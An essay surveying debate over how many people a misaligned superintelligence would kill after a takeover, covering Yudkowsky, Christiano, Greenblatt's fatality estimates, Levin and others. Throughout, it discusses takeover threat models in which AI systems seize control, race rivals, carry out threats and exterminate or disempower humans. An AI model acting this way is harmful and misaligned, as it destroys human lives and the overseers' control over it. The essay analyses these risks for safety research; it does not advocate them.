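Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would send the money only if he wanted to. Similarly, letting sunlight reach Earth would leave a superintelligence with slightly less of everything it wanted, so it would do so only if it cared about something on Earth that needed the light.

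If a superintelligence cared about people, the size of the Solar System would hardly affect whether it could keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Several readers disliked the comparison because Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others answered that he chose the causes himself, and that he would run out of money before he had paid for even three billion things at $77 each. But people asking a superintelligence to spare them would be asking to keep something they already had, which most of us find harder to refuse than a request for a random gift. The readers are right that wealthy people often give a little away, and as Yudkowsky argues, they do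 so because of what they value.

His argument also requires at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight. He expects competition between developers to produce one. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another AI. Customers pay for systems that keep working on hard problems, so developers train for persistence.

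### Could people pay their way?

People might hope to work for the superintelligence in exchange for sunlight. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with a person and an AI that both want hamburgers and cat videos.

| | Energy to make a hamburger | Energy to make a cat video |
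|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

Suppose you make a cat video and trade it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The video takes you 10,000 joules to make, and the two hamburgers would have taken you 20,000. The hamburgers take the AI 10 joules, and the video would have taken it 20. Both of you are better off than if you hadn't traded.

But the AI has saved only 10 joules. If it took your 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 cat videos. Trading with you is better for it than leaving you alone, but taking your energy is far better than either.

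The same problem applies to keeping you alive. Your body uses about 8.6 million joules a day. Even if you could turn all of it into cat videos, you would make 864 a day, while the AI could make 432,000 with the same energy. The AI would gain from feeding you only if you could turn energy into something it wanted more efficiently than the AI could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do that better than a superintelligence.

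*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the failure to the original theory's assumption that each party can refuse to trade. In the economist David Ricardo's example, England and Portugal traded cloth and wine, but each could live on what it made itself, so it traded only if it gained. Horses never had that choice. After the tractor replaced them, owners sold many to be slaughtered for meat, according to a history quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012). Being useful wouldn't guarantee good treatment either, because a conqueror who wants people's labour can force them to work and may take their land as well.

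### The parable of the bees

Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, is more hopeful that people would be useful to a superintelligence. In the essay's thought experiment, some learned bees in 10,000 BC worry that humans are becoming powerful and might one day wipe them out. The risk is real, but the bees overestimate it because they don't understand pollination. Humans turn out to need bees, and now protect them out of self-interest. A superintelligence might likewise find that people offered something it could not easily replace, or might keep them in case they did.

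Brennan-Marquez adds two other ways strong and weak species live together. People mostly avoid jellyfish instead of exterminating them, because swimming away is easier, and we ignore most plankton. Brennan-Marquez argues that greater ability wouldn't necessarily change this, because it makes it easier to avoid a nuisance as well as to eliminate one.

The bees are a weak precedent for a superintelligence, because we protect them only while we lack a cheaper way to pollinate crops. The argument about avoidance also leaves out the value of the land. The more a system can do with a field, the more it gives up by leaving it alone. People have rarely wanted the places where jellyfish and plankton live, but they have wanted rainforests, and Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that indifference has been very bad for many rainforest species. Brennan-Marquez also acknowledges that in some scenarios where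 humans are useful to a superintelligence, they would resemble farm animals.

Our ability to communicate would give us an advantage over most animals. The AI Impacts essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* argues that ants could do valuable jobs for us if we could explain what we wanted. AI systems can already talk to us, so people might keep some niche uses for a while after AI became very powerful. But the essay concedes that people would eventually become less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

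### A very small price

If people can't offer a superintelligence enough to make sparing them worthwhile, they need it to care about them, or someone else to offer it something in return. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, replied to Soares that even a tiny amount of caring might be enough. He thinks a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, rather than 99%.

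Christiano begins by arguing that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone. He guesses that it would end up with between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from building as fast as possible, which would wreck the human habitat. Keeping the Earth liveable might slow the AI down by about a month.

A month's delay matters so little because the AI would have billions of years to use what it collected. The main permanent loss is of distant galaxies that move out of reach as the universe expands. If the AI loses one part in five billion of what it could reach each year, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion.

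The other gains are smaller still. Christiano calls the energy in living things a rounding error compared with the delay. A very powerful AI wouldn't need to kill people for its own safety either. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether people survive. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on all sorts of things, including helping aliens and respecting gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine putting the chance that it cares as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

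Christiano still thinks a takeover could easily kill people, but for reasons other than complete indifference. The most likely reason is conflict between AI systems. As a group, AI systems would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but the delay could be fatal to one of them in a war. If industry doubled every 16 days, the fastest rate in Binder's energy calculations, an AI that paused for a month to protect people would end up with about a quarter as much industry as a rival that didn't.

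A weak AI might also kill many people while taking over. It might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or have no other way to keep itself safe. Finally, an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay its expansion, or dislike people.

### Would it care in the right way?

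Soares replied that the post was only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and admitted he hadn't thought much about the alternatives. He expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he thinks long fights over resources are unlikely. A commenter doubted this, since several AI systems might compete and some might trade with people. Others answered that the systems could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out, as rival colonial powers fought each other but still conquered other peoples.

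Soares thinks it is moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like people. But such an AI might replace us with a version it liked better, which Soares counts as killing us. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals. With enough power, they could alter nature until little of the original was left. Making an AI care even a tiny bit about actual people seems to Soares almost as hard as making it share human values in general.

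Another commenter suggested that an AI that had learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, without wanting to create more of them. This seems more plausible than a special fondness for humans, because the AI wouldn't have to prefer us to everything else it could make. But it would have to keep respecting boundaries as it became far more powerful, and that is hard to test in training. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that future AI will work differently from today's language models and won't be even "slightly nice" unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough.

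### Putting numbers on it

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate how many people would die in an AI takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, presents the estimate, which Greenblatt describes as low-effort and very speculative. It counts people as dead if the AIs change them into extremely different people without their consent, but not if the AIs copy their minds into a computer and they agree to this or would agree on reflection. It defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

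| Cause | People who die, on average | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 25% | 5% |
| AIs that want to kill people or remake them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore about half of everyone alive.

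The figures for industrial expansion depend on whether the AIs have any motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die without one, but gives an 85% chance that there is at least a small motive, either because the AIs care or because somebody else would reward them for it. If there is, he gives about a 20% chance that it isn't enough, for example because the AIs are racing each other or never get around to such a tiny priority.

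Impatience could also outweigh a small motive to spare people. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of what it wanted, compared with one part in 60 billion without this impatience. That is far more than an AI would accept if it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare people.

Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt raises this to about 75%, partly because he sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive. That leaves a 25% chance that most people die from the expansion.

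Changing one guess at a time shows which ones matter most. On Greenblatt's figures, about 70% of people survive the expansion, 75% of those survive the takeover, and perhaps 94% of those escape AIs that want to kill or remake them. Multiplying these rates gives 49% alive. The table assumes that the three dangers are independent and that nobody survives the expansion unless the AIs have a motive to spare people.

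| Change to one guess | People who die, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| The AIs certainly have at least a small motive | 42% |
| There is only a 10–15% chance that they have one | 91–94% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 34% |
| The takeover itself kills half of people | 67% |
| No AI wants to kill or remake people | 48% |

The chance that an AI would have a small motive to spare people matters most and is the hardest number to justify. One critic, commenting on Greenblatt's notes, accepted the argument's structure but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. The critic gave only about a 1% chance that training would make an AI care about people in a way that kept them alive, reasoning that developers who succeeded that well would probably have prevented the takeover. If they partly succeeded, the critic thought the AI would more likely fill the world with crude simulated humans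 who praised its work all day.

This is a good reason to doubt the 85%, but it doesn't show that the chance is close to 1%. An AI might learn some reluctance to kill and still take over because its makers failed to limit its ambition. Few people who seize power are indifferent to every life they could take.

### A small share or a small amount?

"Caring slightly" about people can mean two things. A system might be willing to use a billionth of its resources to keep them alive, or it might value their survival as much as some fixed, modest quantity of other things. If the system had the resources of many galaxies, the first kind of caring would lead it to spare people and the second would not.

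The same critic gives an example of the fixed kind. The AI loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing all eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. But if it could eventually reach 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a month's delay would lose it about 33 billion stars. At that rate, it would accept a delay of only about ten minutes to spare everyone.

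An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people would easily accept the month's delay. Greenblatt's argument requires an AI that cares about people in this way, or one with a strong enough rule against killing. Many people seem to have such a rule, and would refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet in exchange for any number of empty galaxies. Training might not give an AI the same rule, even if the AI would prefer, other things being equal, that people stayed alive.

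Even an AI that accepted some delay might not leave the Earth as it is. Greenblatt expects that preserving the planet would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and that keeping only digital copies of them would take even fewer. An AI with a very weak motive to spare people might therefore save them but still boil the oceans.

### Would half of humanity die?

In a 2026 reply on LessWrong, John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compares this pattern to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

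Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives, kept as if in a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

The two estimates describe more similar outcomes than they seem to, because an average death toll of half of humanity could combine many cases in which hardly anyone dies with others in which nearly everyone does. The important disagreement is about whether an AI could disarm people without killing them. Levin thinks that would usually be harder for it than extermination, and that few AIs would care enough about people to do it but not enough to avoid billions of deaths. Greenblatt thinks killing fewer people might sometimes help an AI,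 for example by letting it keep human allies.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh galaxies against lives so calmly. When today's systems defy people, he writes, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona. A superintelligence that did the same might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

### Payment from far away

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else would give it something in return. It might expect to meet aliens one day and sell them living humans or recordings of human brains. Some theorists think it could also make deals with beings it could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do. Philosophers call this acausal trade. Those beings might include humans elsewhere who had kept control of their own AI.

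Greenblatt takes these possibilities seriously because keeping people alive would take so few resources that only a few distant buyers would need to be interested. A related argument is that other powerful beings would distrust an AI that had killed its makers. But a buyer might prefer a stored copy to a living society, or want something different from what people want for themselves. Beings that didn't count humans as possible trading partners might also not see killing them as treacherous. The critic who doubted that an AI would care put a 5–10% chance on trade with aliens. Soares finds some versions plausible but has never been persuaded by the theory behind deals without contact.

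### Survival without control

People could survive a takeover and still lose all influence over the future. For example, the critic's imaginary AI gains 1,000 points by using a star itself and only 10 by giving the star to people. It would give up millions of stars rather than kill everyone, but it would never give people a star they didn't need to survive.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future of this kind, in which a superintelligence allows people only a small share of resources. Their lives might still be very good. It argues that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity could do so as well as that share permitted, and that people could still make their own decisions, though they could never choose to have a larger share.

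Property rights might not protect even that share. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked how we could respect the property rights of dogs. We would have trouble confirming that a dog had understood a sale, and somebody would soon cheat it out of everything it owned. People who could be cheated as easily would depend on a regular allowance from the superintelligence, much as pets depend on their owners.

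How bad it would be for a superintelligence to keep people captive depends on one's values. One reader thought it better to be a happy pet than to be dead, while another worried that an AI that cared about people in the wrong way could make their lives worse than death. Soares cares mainly about what happens to the wider universe, and regards a small human reserve as a minor consolation. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. The commenter argued that warning them of near-certain death when captivity is more likely would mislead them, just as climate campaigners would mislead people by saying that one missed target would soon kill everyone.

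Christiano and Greenblatt don't think their lower estimates make a takeover acceptable. Christiano considers the probability of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he also cares a great deal about whether humanity gets to build a flourishing civilisation.
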